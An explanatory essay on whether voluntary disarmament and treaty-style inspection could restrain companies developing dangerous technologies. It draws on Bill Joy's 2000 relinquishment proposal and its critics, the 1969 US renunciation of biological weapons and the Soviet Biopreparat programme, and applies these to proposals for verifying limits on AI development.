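# Voluntary Disarmament and Weapons-Style Inspection of Companies Developing Dangerous Technologies

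## What would disarmament and inspection mean for a company?

Voluntary disarmament means giving up a dangerous capability or line of work without being forced to. A party may do it alone, or on condition that others do the same. Weapons-style inspection means letting outsiders enter the places where forbidden work could happen and check for it. Governments developed both practices to deal with one another's arsenals. In 2000 the American computer scientist Bill Joy proposed extending them to private developers of new technologies, and people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have since proposed pauses, audits, bills and treaties along similar lines. The difficulties are mostly practical. A company has to consider its competitors and trade secrets, and unlike a state, it operates under a government that can send in the police.

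### Some terms

The danger that Joy and later writers have in mind is called existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", as quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry. Human extinction is the obvious case, but a permanent global tyranny would also count. Philosophers haven't settled the exact definition. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define it by a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. Nobody can repair damage on this scale, so an inspection that catches the culprit only afterwards is worth very little.

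Equipment, materials or knowledge are dual-use if they can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. This is common in biology. Vaccine makers need the same pathogens that a weapons programme would need, and botulinum toxin, a classic biological weapons agent, is also a medicine.

Disarmament and arms control are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Coming to Terms with Security* (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), a lexicon for officials and students, defines disarmament as reducing military capabilities or banning whole categories of weapons. Arms control limits how a party deploys or uses its weapons, and may leave it just as strong as before. A government can do either alone, though arms control usually comes by agreement. A laboratory would be disarming if it destroyed its stock of a pathogen and closed the programme, but would be under arms control if it kept the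 stock and accepted a limit on its size.

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. The standard introduction is *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, which shares its title with the lexicon. The handbook distinguishes verification from monitoring, which is only the gathering of evidence. A camera can monitor a site, but someone has to decide whether the footage shows a breach. Disarmament can happen without either, and before the Second World War states mostly trusted each other to comply.

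### From a rule to a consequence

A complete ban is almost always easier to check than a limit, because a single forbidden item proves a violation and inspectors don't have to count. According to UNIDIR and VERTIC, this encouraged American and Soviet negotiators to ban all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1987 treaty rather than keep a small number.

The party next makes a declaration, which is a formal statement of its relevant sites, materials and activities. The declaration gives inspectors something to compare with what they find. It also makes cheating riskier, since a party that hides a site has now lied about it in writing. A declaration can mislead in two ways, which inspectors have to investigate differently. The party may have misdescribed what happens at a declared site, or it may have left a site out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al.,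 2025) organises its whole scheme for AI around this split between declared and undeclared activity. Undeclared activity is harder to rule out, because inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about.

A routine inspection is a visit to a declared site under agreed rules, made without any accusation. Staff at the site usually know the schedule and can prepare. Some treaties add random or short-notice visits to keep some surprise, and these don't imply guilt either. Real inspections rarely reach the ideal of "anytime anywhere" access. Inspectors work within a mandate that limits their equipment, their time and where they may go, and the site's operator may be able to shield secrets under rules known as managed access.

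A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one party requests because it suspects another of a violation, and states treat the request as an accusation. Most multilateral treaties put the request before a governing body. Under a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, the inspection needs a vote in favour, so the suspect's allies can block it by withholding their votes. Approval and travel take time, and an unwilling host can be slow with the paperwork. UNIDIR and VERTIC acknowledge that inspectors may well take longer to arrive for a challenge inspection than for an ordinary short-notice visit.

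After a visit, inspectors report what they saw, but governments generally decide whether it amounts to a violation and whether the violation was a clerical slip or a deliberate breach. Treaty members then decide separately how to respond. They can ask for a correction, suspend the offender's rights or technical aid, and in serious cases go to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. In 1993 the United States showed the Council satellite images to support its charge that North Korea was breaking its nuclear commitments. The Council did not act, and four governments dealt with the matter through a separate arrangement.

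No inspection system catches every violation. UNIDIR and VERTIC set a more modest standard, which is to have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. This is sensible for tanks, because one hidden tank makes little military difference. The standard is much harder to meet if a single hidden laboratory could do irreversible harm.

### How a treaty reaches a private laboratory

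Treaties bind states, so a treaty and its international inspectors have authority over a company only through national law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, requires each member state to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. Each state must also set up a National Authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the text under *Article VII National Implementation Measures*.

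Alder Laboratories, an invented firm, processes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. Alder need not change anything on the day its country joins the CWC. Parliament then passes a law that makes it a crime to produce chemical weapons and, as an OPCW checklist for legislators advises, requires companies to report what the government needs for its declarations. Alder sends its figures to the National Authority, which includes the plant in the country's declaration. When OPCW inspectors arrive for a routine inspection, Alder's managers let them in because national law requires it.

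Now suppose a neighbouring government suspects that Alder is making mustard gas. It cannot bring a treaty complaint against Alder, so it has to request a challenge inspection on the territory of Alder's country. Any finding of violation would be against that country, and any prison sentences for Alder's directors would come from a domestic court. If the country had not joined the treaty, the inspectors would have no treaty right to enter.

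How well a treaty binds companies depends on the domestic law that implements it. *Self-Executing Treaties, Criminal Law, and Bond v. United States* (2013), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, explains that the CWC is not "self-executing" in the United States, so private parties answer to the statute that Congress passed to carry it out. Prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under that statute for using toxic chemicals against a personal rival. Nobody disputed that the treaty bound the United States, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the statute to reach her conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), three of the justices would have gone further and held that the treaty power gave the federal government no authority to punish her.

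A government can inspect its own companies without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the techniques they describe for checking on rival states could also serve domestic regulation.

### From an oath to international custody

The proposals run from promises that nobody checks to arrangements that leave a company very little to decide. From weakest to strongest:

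1. Scientists swear an oath not to do certain work. It binds individual consciences, and an employer can look for someone who hasn't sworn.
2. A company pauses by its own decision. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced such a delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* gives its length as at least six weeks, before the main training of the next model. The company chose the length and could change its mind.
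3. A company invites an outside evaluator in. Anthropic did this too: its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The host still sets terms. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.
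4. A national inspector enters under a statute, as drug and food inspectors do, and the company breaks the law by refusing. The inspector's authority normally stops at the border.
5. An international inspectorate checks declarations and visits sites in many countries. The OPCW is one. Another is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff inspect nuclear plants and interview scientists.
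6. States ban the dangerous work and place the equipment for it under international custody. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, come close to this. Their draft treaty would prohibit training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It would also outlaw holding more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

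This ordering is roughly by how little depends on the company's goodwill, which isn't quite the same as how much an inspector sees. An invited evaluator with a staff badge may learn more in a month than a treaty inspector who gets two days and a guided tour, but the company can't withdraw the treaty inspector's access.

### Three tests of feasibility

Can an inspector tell forbidden work from permitted work? Dual use makes this hard, though not equally hard everywhere. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, compares two cases. Nerve agents such as sarin have no legitimate use, and a military stockpile runs to many tons. Biological agents matter in small amounts and have peaceful uses, and a modern drug plant can flush all trace of them from its pipes within hours, so a judgement may come down to what the owner intended. (The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons,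 the BWC, has no inspectorate.)

Whether inspection can work for AI depends on what inspectors try to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful because they would monitor the chips, which are expensive, specialised, and needed by the thousand for the most advanced models. Both views can be right, because an inspector might prove that a company stayed under a computing limit without knowing whether the limit was set at the right level. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own scheme.

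Inspecting a company under a treaty involves two consents, first the state's and then the company's. States want to see everything their rivals have and show little of their own, and since the rules normally apply equally to all, they accept less intrusive inspections than they would like to impose on others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for much of the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites and other remote surveillance. Once a state has agreed to a treaty, it can compel its companies to comply, but their objections already matter during the negotiations. UNIDIR and VERTIC report that firms fear bad publicity, leaked trade secrets, and the cost of staff time. They also report that the chemical industry's early fears about the CWC had not come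 true by 2003. That is encouraging, but the chemical industry's ordinary products were mostly not under suspicion.

Whether compliance by some companies matters while others continue depends on how the harm would come about. Suppose ten laboratories each run an independent 1% risk per year of leaking a deadly pathogen. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If one laboratory closes, the chance falls to about 8.6%, so the closure removes roughly that laboratory's share of the danger, whatever the others do. But if ten companies are racing towards a single invention that would endanger everyone once it existed, one company's withdrawal may change only when the invention arrives and who builds it first.

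Most writers on AI treaties think that AI looks more like the race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes letting a signatory leave on four months' notice. A data centre of the relevant size has been built in about that time, so the signatory could leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that had started building.

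Amodei proposes slowing down somewhat while staying ahead in the race. He calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. But he wants the pause to start as soon as possible, before any agreement exists, partly to show China that the offer is serious. States have used unilateral disarmament to send this kind of signal, which can be worthwhile even if the restraint itself gains only a few months.

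## What did Bill Joy propose in 2000?

In 2000 Bill Joy was chief scientist and co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, known for his work on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language. His alarm about technology began in autumn 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil predict that humans would merge with intelligent robots. A year later, in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000), he asked only for a discussion of the subject. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a long essay for the magazine *Wired*, he argued that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and that someone should check that they had stopped.

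### The case for relinquishment

Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building machines and materials atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included artificial intelligence, partly because their products might copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered virus can spread around the world from a single release, and Joy feared that molecular machines and intelligent robots could do the same. He also thought that small groups would be able to make them. He wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them," whereas a nuclear weapon requires scarce material and closely guarded information.

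Joy's claims about self-copying and about knowledge being enough haven't held up equally well. Viruses do copy themselves, and a small laboratory can work on them, but the self-copying molecular machines he expected within about twenty years haven't appeared. Anyone who gets hold of a finished AI model's files can copy it, but training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, so Joy has so far been wrong to think that knowledge alone would be enough. This helps inspectors, who can do little about what people know.

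Joy's next premise was that companies were developing the new technologies, whereas governments had developed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, largely in their own laboratories. The promise of cures and enormous profits motivated the companies, and competition pushed them on. Joy told Casey Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* that he worried less about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous outcome.

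Joy considered building defences but rejected the idea. Leading physicists had thought President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles was nonsense. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had suggested protective molecular machines that would act as an immune system for the planet, but Joy replied that they might attack living things, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. For genetics and robotics, he simply asserted that defences would come too late and be at least as dangerous as the threat. He thought escaping into space wouldn't help either, since most people would stay behind and the dangers might follow those who left. He therefore saw relinquishment as "the only realistic alternative".

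Joy's rejection of defences is the weakest part of his argument. He told Walker that a defence has to be perfect, because it must stop every virus and an attacker needs only one to get through. But if one failure is fatal, relinquishment has to be perfect too, since a single laboratory that carries on could cause the disaster. If some failures are survivable, imperfect vaccines and imperfect inspections are both worth having. Joy's premises support pursuing both defences and relinquishment, and six years later he was investing in vaccines.

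Joy was also vague about what people should give up. He defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but never listed which kinds. Several critics assumed he meant whole fields.

### How Joy would check on companies

Joy took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he described as unilateral and without preconditions. As he understood it, the United States had realised that these weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so its own research might end up arming terrorists and hostile states. Giving them up was in America's interest whatever other countries did. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy hoped that abolishing nuclear weapons, or at least cutting them to about 100 worldwide, would help make relinquishment a habit.

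The example applies imperfectly to companies, because the American government gave up a weapon, while a biotechnology firm might have to give up the product whose sales pay its staff. Joy recognised this difference, and wrote that the major task would be to apply the experience of the treaties to technologies that are "naturally much more commercial than military".

Joy's plan takes up only a few paragraphs. Companies would come under a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale". Inspectors would check cyberspace as well as physical facilities, which makes sense if researchers increasingly design on computers. To make this openness tolerable, companies would get new forms of protection for their intellectual property, though Joy didn't describe any. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom. Scientists and engineers would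 also adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and blow the whistle on violations "even at high personal cost".

No such regime for biological weapons existed in 2000. The BWC had no inspectors, and governments were still negotiating the protocol that might have created them. Joy mentions this preparatory work and may have had it in mind. Even so, he was asking companies to accept inspection on a huge scale when states had not yet accepted it for their own biological laboratories.

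Joy's best contribution is the rule that verification becomes harder in direct proportion to "the difficulty of distinguishing relinquished from legitimate activities". He thought nuclear inspection was comparatively easy in 1945 because civilian and military work were reasonably separate and instruments could detect radioactivity. Inspectors of dual-use work in biology have neither advantage.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters that inspectors can recognise honest work. Suppose that 10 laboratories out of 1,000 are doing forbidden work, and that inspectors catch nine of them. If the inspectors also flag a tenth of the innocent laboratories, they will wrongly accuse 99, and eleven out of every twelve accusations will be wrong. If they still catch nine but flag only one innocent laboratory in a thousand, about nine accusations in ten will be right.

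Joy's rule is incomplete because an inspector first has to find the laboratory. If the work needs no large facility, even work that is clearly not legitimate research might go on in a rented room. A working system would need declarations and some way to search for undeclared sites, and Joy discussed neither. He also did not say who would employ the inspectors, or what would happen to a company that refused them entry or failed an inspection.

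Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, wrote that Joy offered few practical measures beyond relinquishment itself. Joy later told Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, that a set of solutions would have made the essay less striking. He may also have had little confidence in any solution. In an interview for a news report just before the essay came out, he told Markoff (2000) that he doubted anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world.

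### Could anyone stop the research?

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the danger, and often defended him against people who thought the technologies were impossible. But in *Promise and Peril* (2000) he argued that nobody could abandon a field like nanotechnology. Engineers in many industries are making things smaller for their own reasons, so there is no single project for a government to cancel. He argued that a company or country that gave up technological progress would be committing "economic suicide", and that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would be the only ones with the expertise.

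This is a good argument against banning miniaturisation. It doesn't follow that every product of miniaturisation is inevitable, or that a delay would be worthless. The point about going underground is stronger, but it depends on what the work requires. A terrorist could hide a small pathogen laboratory much more easily than a hall full of AI chips.

The harshest reply was *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), from Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. A copy on Kurzweil's website has no byline, but the philosopher Max More almost certainly wrote the essay. More sent out a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), which has the same headline and attributes the argument to him.

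More thought it was obvious that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical and military benefits. He argued that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect, and that enforcing a wider ban would produce a "frightening dystopia". He thought partial success would be worse than none because responsible developers would stop while hateful or authoritarian ones carried on. He wrote that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament". He wanted open societies to speed up instead and concentrate on protection.

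The record on nuclear weapons is better than More suggests, since only nine countries have them after eighty years. His objection to disarmament depends on whether owning a dangerous technology protects its owner. A stock of plague bacteria is no defence against another country's plague, so a government that destroys its stock gives up little safety. An advanced AI system might well help its owner defend against other AI systems, so the objection is serious for AI.

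More also considered relinquishment unethical. Billions of people suffer from diseases that these technologies might cure, and he described ageing and death as a "serial extinction" already under way. People do die when cures are delayed, and anyone who proposes to halt medical research has to account for those deaths. But a catastrophe would kill the same patients and end all hope of later cures, so the comparison depends on how likely each outcome is. More put the chance of successful global relinquishment at practically zero. He also wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it wouldn't be the most ethical choice for people who value the free pursuit of knowledge, an objection that better inspections would not answer.

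A decade later, in *Accelerating AI*, the Northwestern University law professor John McGinnis (2010) raised similar objections to giving up AI. He argued that states would not abandon technology so useful in war, and that if the United States did, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. He thought a global treaty would face the same obstacles that nuclear disarmament has faced with Iran and North Korea, and would be much harder to verify. Building a nuclear bomb takes substantial infrastructure, but there are many routes to advanced AI and, he wrote, researchers can work on it in a garage. He doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents.

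The military argument is still persuasive, but the garage argument has not been true of the most capable systems, because training them takes more chips than a garage can hold. McGinnis could still be right if better methods let a small laboratory train a dangerous model on ordinary computers.

### Would an oath help?

The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* pointed out that the Institute for Social Invention in London had proposed an oath before Joy did. In it, scientists, engineers and executives vow to practise their profession "with conscience and dignity".

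McGinnis gives four reasons why an oath against dangerous AI research would fail. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they don't share Joy's forecast. Governments would not let their scientists keep it when national defence was at stake. Private companies would reward people for breaking it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep it would struggle, because it is hard to predict which discoveries will advance AI.

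McGinnis is probably right that an oath could not stop the research. But he is wrong to call it Joy's "principal idea" for carrying out relinquishment. Joy first described checks on companies, which McGinnis passes over, and then said that verification would "also require" the oath. An oath meant to expose violations can work even if far fewer people keep it. Suppose that 50 people know about a forbidden project, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure would be lower because colleagues share loyalties and fears, but the project could still be exposed even if most of them broke their oath.

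McGinnis's fourth reason is the hardest to answer. An employee who can't tell whether a project is forbidden has nothing to report, so whistleblowers face the same problem Joy identified for inspectors.

McGinnis wanted the American government to fund research on "friendly" AI rather than impose a ban. By friendly AI he meant AI with human-like abilities that won't decide on its own to harm people. Because officials don't know enough to write detailed requirements or even to set a prize, panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, much as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine. The programme would start small. McGinnis hoped that friendly AI would keep a lead over other kinds and help contain them. He also expected it to help governments judge the risks of other new technologies.

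Grants are much easier to introduce than inspections because researchers apply for them willingly, but they don't restrain anyone who doesn't apply. A company with a faster and more dangerous method could ignore the programme and take the lead. McGinnis admits that success isn't guaranteed. Funding safety research is worthwhile, but a government could also inspect companies.

### Narrower limits and social pressure

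Kurzweil instead proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that nanotechnologists should not develop machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. He also suggested banning self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. A permitted machine would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

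Kurzweil's server design is an improvement by Joy's rule, since an inspector could examine how a machine works without guessing what its owner intends. Kurzweil also wanted regulators and police surveillance, so he wasn't relying on goodwill alone. Unfortunately, as he acknowledged, the server design is impossible in biology, where organisms carry their own genetic code. His most promising safeguard therefore didn't apply to engineered pathogens, the nearest of the dangers he discussed.

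He took some comfort from how computer viruses had been handled. Defences had improved along with the threat, and he estimated the damage at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He expected a far more intense response to anything that could kill on a large scale. But programmers have learned from repeated outbreaks, and even an intense response would come too late if the first release killed on that scale.

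John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who had recently published a book on information technology and society, thought Joy had tunnel vision. In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001) they recalled a physicist who promised household uranium power in 1940, and experts who in 1974 still expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. The country ended up with about 100. These forecasters had looked only at the technology and missed the politics, costs and protests that would shape it.

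Genetically modified food is their best example. The industry seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Within a few years, protesters, regulators and shoppers had turned against it, and the agricultural company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize turned up in other crops.

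This is evidence that companies sometimes back down without a treaty or an inspector. It worked because shoppers could refuse to buy the product. They can't stop a laboratory experiment that way, and they have little reason to boycott a dangerous technology whose products they enjoy.

Brown and Duguid also pointed out that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading, and the first self-copying machines would be fragile enough for people to control. That makes an accidental apocalypse less likely, but it is less reassuring about something that a skilled person has designed to survive. They also wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the learning or language of a five-year-old, but language models have since proved them wrong.

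These critics were closer to Joy than they realised. They criticised him for relying on principled individuals to refuse dangerous work, and called for "radically new institutions". An inspectorate for private laboratories would be such an institution, and Joy had told Walker that the necessary institutions did not exist and that people would have to develop them.

### What Joy said later

Joy got some of the discussion he had asked for. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Innovation in the Biosciences*, the Academy held meetings in 2000 and 2001, and a working group examined the claim by Joy and others that existing controls on new technology were dangerously inadequate.

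Joy told Reiss in 2003 that he stood by everything he had written. He had drafted two versions of a follow-up book, but was holding back the second because he wasn't satisfied with his own prescriptions. He still wanted an oath, but now thought scientific communities should police themselves because centralised government strategies don't work. When Reiss asked what would get scientists to accept being told what to do, Joy answered "catastrophe".

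By 2004 Joy had turned to insurance. The New York Times' *Proceed With Caution* (2004) reported that he put the probability of a "civilization-changing event" as high as 50%, and wanted companies to insure themselves against catastrophe if their peers considered their research risky. He also wanted scientific guilds to control access to dangerous information. An extract in the Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy in NYT require insurance for risky research* adds that a guild could deny a company genetic data, and that the cost of insurance could bankrupt the company.

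In a 2006 talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy suggested that a drug maker should have to convince an actuary, rather than a regulator, that its product was safe. In an interview summarised in KurzweilAI's *How much do we need to know?* (2006), he explained that the most dangerous products would become so expensive that companies would withdraw them. By then he had abandoned the book and joined a venture capital firm, which had just raised $200 million for defences against pandemics. He and Kurzweil had also written a newspaper article against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

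Insurance would suit many companies better than inspection, but a footnote to Joy's 2000 *Wired* essay cites David Forrest's argument that no developer could ever bear the cost of destroying the biosphere. Joy concluded that this left only government regulation, which he called "not a comforting thought". Insurance could still cover a harmful drug or a contained laboratory leak, but an actuary would need to know what was going on inside the laboratory to price the risk, so the company would probably have to let someone in to look.

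## Did giving up biological weapons voluntarily work?

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare, dispose of its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. Joy later called this a "shining example" of relinquishment. The decision seems to have served the United States fairly well, but it didn't persuade the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons and then built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

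### What the United States gave up

The American programme had laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas and a proving ground in Utah. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a guide to the declassified documents, describes some of the programme's experiments. In Utah, researchers blew Q fever bacteria over vaccinated volunteers strapped to chairs. In New York, they rehearsed an attack by dropping light bulbs full of simulated agents in the subway. The stockpile included 220 pounds of anthrax.

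Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme. Protesters were already angry about American use of herbicides in the Vietnam War, which was at its height. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson sent studies to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, arguing that biological weapons were very risky and of little use. In October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, urged Kissinger to end the offensive programme and destroy the stocks. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research and some protection against technological surprise. After six months, the reviewers concluded that the weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage.

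Nixon publicly justified giving up biological weapons by saying that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics (*Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969). He also enjoyed the politics of the decision and, according to Wampler, had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

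Nixon's statement doesn't mention Joy's reason, the fear of arming others, but that fear may well have influenced the decision. Secret field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a huge scale. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* considers it plausible that defence planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon that poorer countries could use to offset American nuclear power. On this reading, Nixon gave up biological weapons partly to suggest, misleadingly, that they weren't worth having.

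The renunciation was selective. Under the formal order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did. He also kept the U.S. nuclear arsenal.

Toxins are poisonous chemicals that living things produce, so they didn't fit neatly into the category of either biological or chemical weapons. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of a toxin meant to incapacitate people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making toxins, whether from bacteria or by chemical synthesis. Nixon rejected both methods in February 1970. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) treats the two announcements as parts of one renunciation. Without the second, the military could have kept stockpiling some of the same poisons by classifying them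 as chemical weapons.

### What remained

In July 1970 Laird sent Nixon a plan to destroy the stocks, cut the research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and transfer the Fort Detrick laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. Fort Detrick kept a military institute for defensive research.

Nixon's order also allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents when a defence required it. The exception is reasonable, because testing a vaccine against a weapon requires some knowledge of the weapon. But it makes the boundary between permitted and banned research depend on the researcher's purpose, which an inspector can't see. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret American biodefence work that included a plan to engineer a potentially deadlier anthrax. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) cites diplomatic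 sources as saying that the United States had left this work out of its annual declarations to other treaty members.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) disobeyed Nixon's order to destroy its biological weapons material, even though he had the authority to give it and the agency was part of his own government. In 1975 a Senate committee found that the agency had for years kept a small stock of agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax. A chief executive who announces that a company has stopped some line of work may be equally unaware that part of the company has not complied.

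### The treaty

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in August 1969, three months before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. A joint ban would have been much harder to negotiate because several governments, including the American one, still valued their chemical weapons. Nixon separated the two categories and endorsed the principles of the British draft. The Soviet Union accepted a treaty on biological weapons alone in 1971.

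The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons. The American decision to give up biological weapons helped, because other countries could no longer object that Washington was asking them to give up weapons it was keeping. But the treaty had no inspectors, and a complaint about cheating would go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action.

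### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet programme dated from the 1920s, and by the late 1960s it was doing badly. One of its scientists later claimed that military commanders had considered closing it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains why the leadership expanded it instead. Under Stalin and Khrushchev, the state had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, leaving Soviet biology far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, saw that the new techniques of genetic engineering could close the gap and that the military would pay for them. According to former colleagues, he said the Party would give nothing for ten new drugs but "full support" for one weapon. Between 1969 and 1971, the leadership decided to build a second, much larger programme, just as the Americans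 were closing theirs.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities in the Soviet programme, and nearly 50 institutes and production plants working under civilian cover. Many of these belonged to Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that the government set up in 1973, the year after it signed the treaty. Scientists there tried to engineer bacteria and viruses that would make better weapons than natural strains. A visitor to a Biopreparat institute would have seen fermenters, microbiologists and some genuine medical research.

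In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The outbreak made Western governments suspicious, but they organised no joint response. They didn't learn the full extent of the programme until senior scientists defected. The first was Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected in 1989.

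That record casts doubt on Joy's idea that scientists would expose violations. Thousands of people must have known that something was wrong, but it took sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded for one of its senior figures to defect. Employees of a company in a democracy risk much less by speaking out, though owning shares in the company may discourage them.

Zilinskas's account suggests that the American renunciation did not encourage the Soviet expansion. A Soviet decree of 1967 had already called for preparations to match an American programme, and Ovchinnikov could argue that the Pentagon would soon apply genetic engineering to weapons. The Soviet leadership apparently never believed that the Americans had stopped. The United States may have contributed to this disbelief. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a covert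 American campaign in the late 1960s that deceived Moscow into thinking there was a secret American programme. The historians whose book it summarises call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

If the Soviet leaders were afraid of an American programme, inspections of American laboratories might have helped by weakening Ovchinnikov's case, although he would still have wanted money for genetics. A party that really has disarmed has its own reasons to let inspectors in.

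### Visits to laboratories and drug companies

After Pasechnik's defection, the American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to open Biopreparat's sites. The British weapons inspector David Kelly took part in the visits that followed and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002).

The first visits, to four institutes in January 1991, went badly. The two sides had to negotiate the sites, the length of each visit and the vaccinations, which gave the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to smallpox research, but their superiors contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said that some enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

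Soviet inspectors toured four American sites that December. They saw derelict production and weapons-filling equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the Americans had mothballed their capability for later use. The claim was self-serving but awkward to refute, because the old equipment couldn't show what the Americans intended to do with it.

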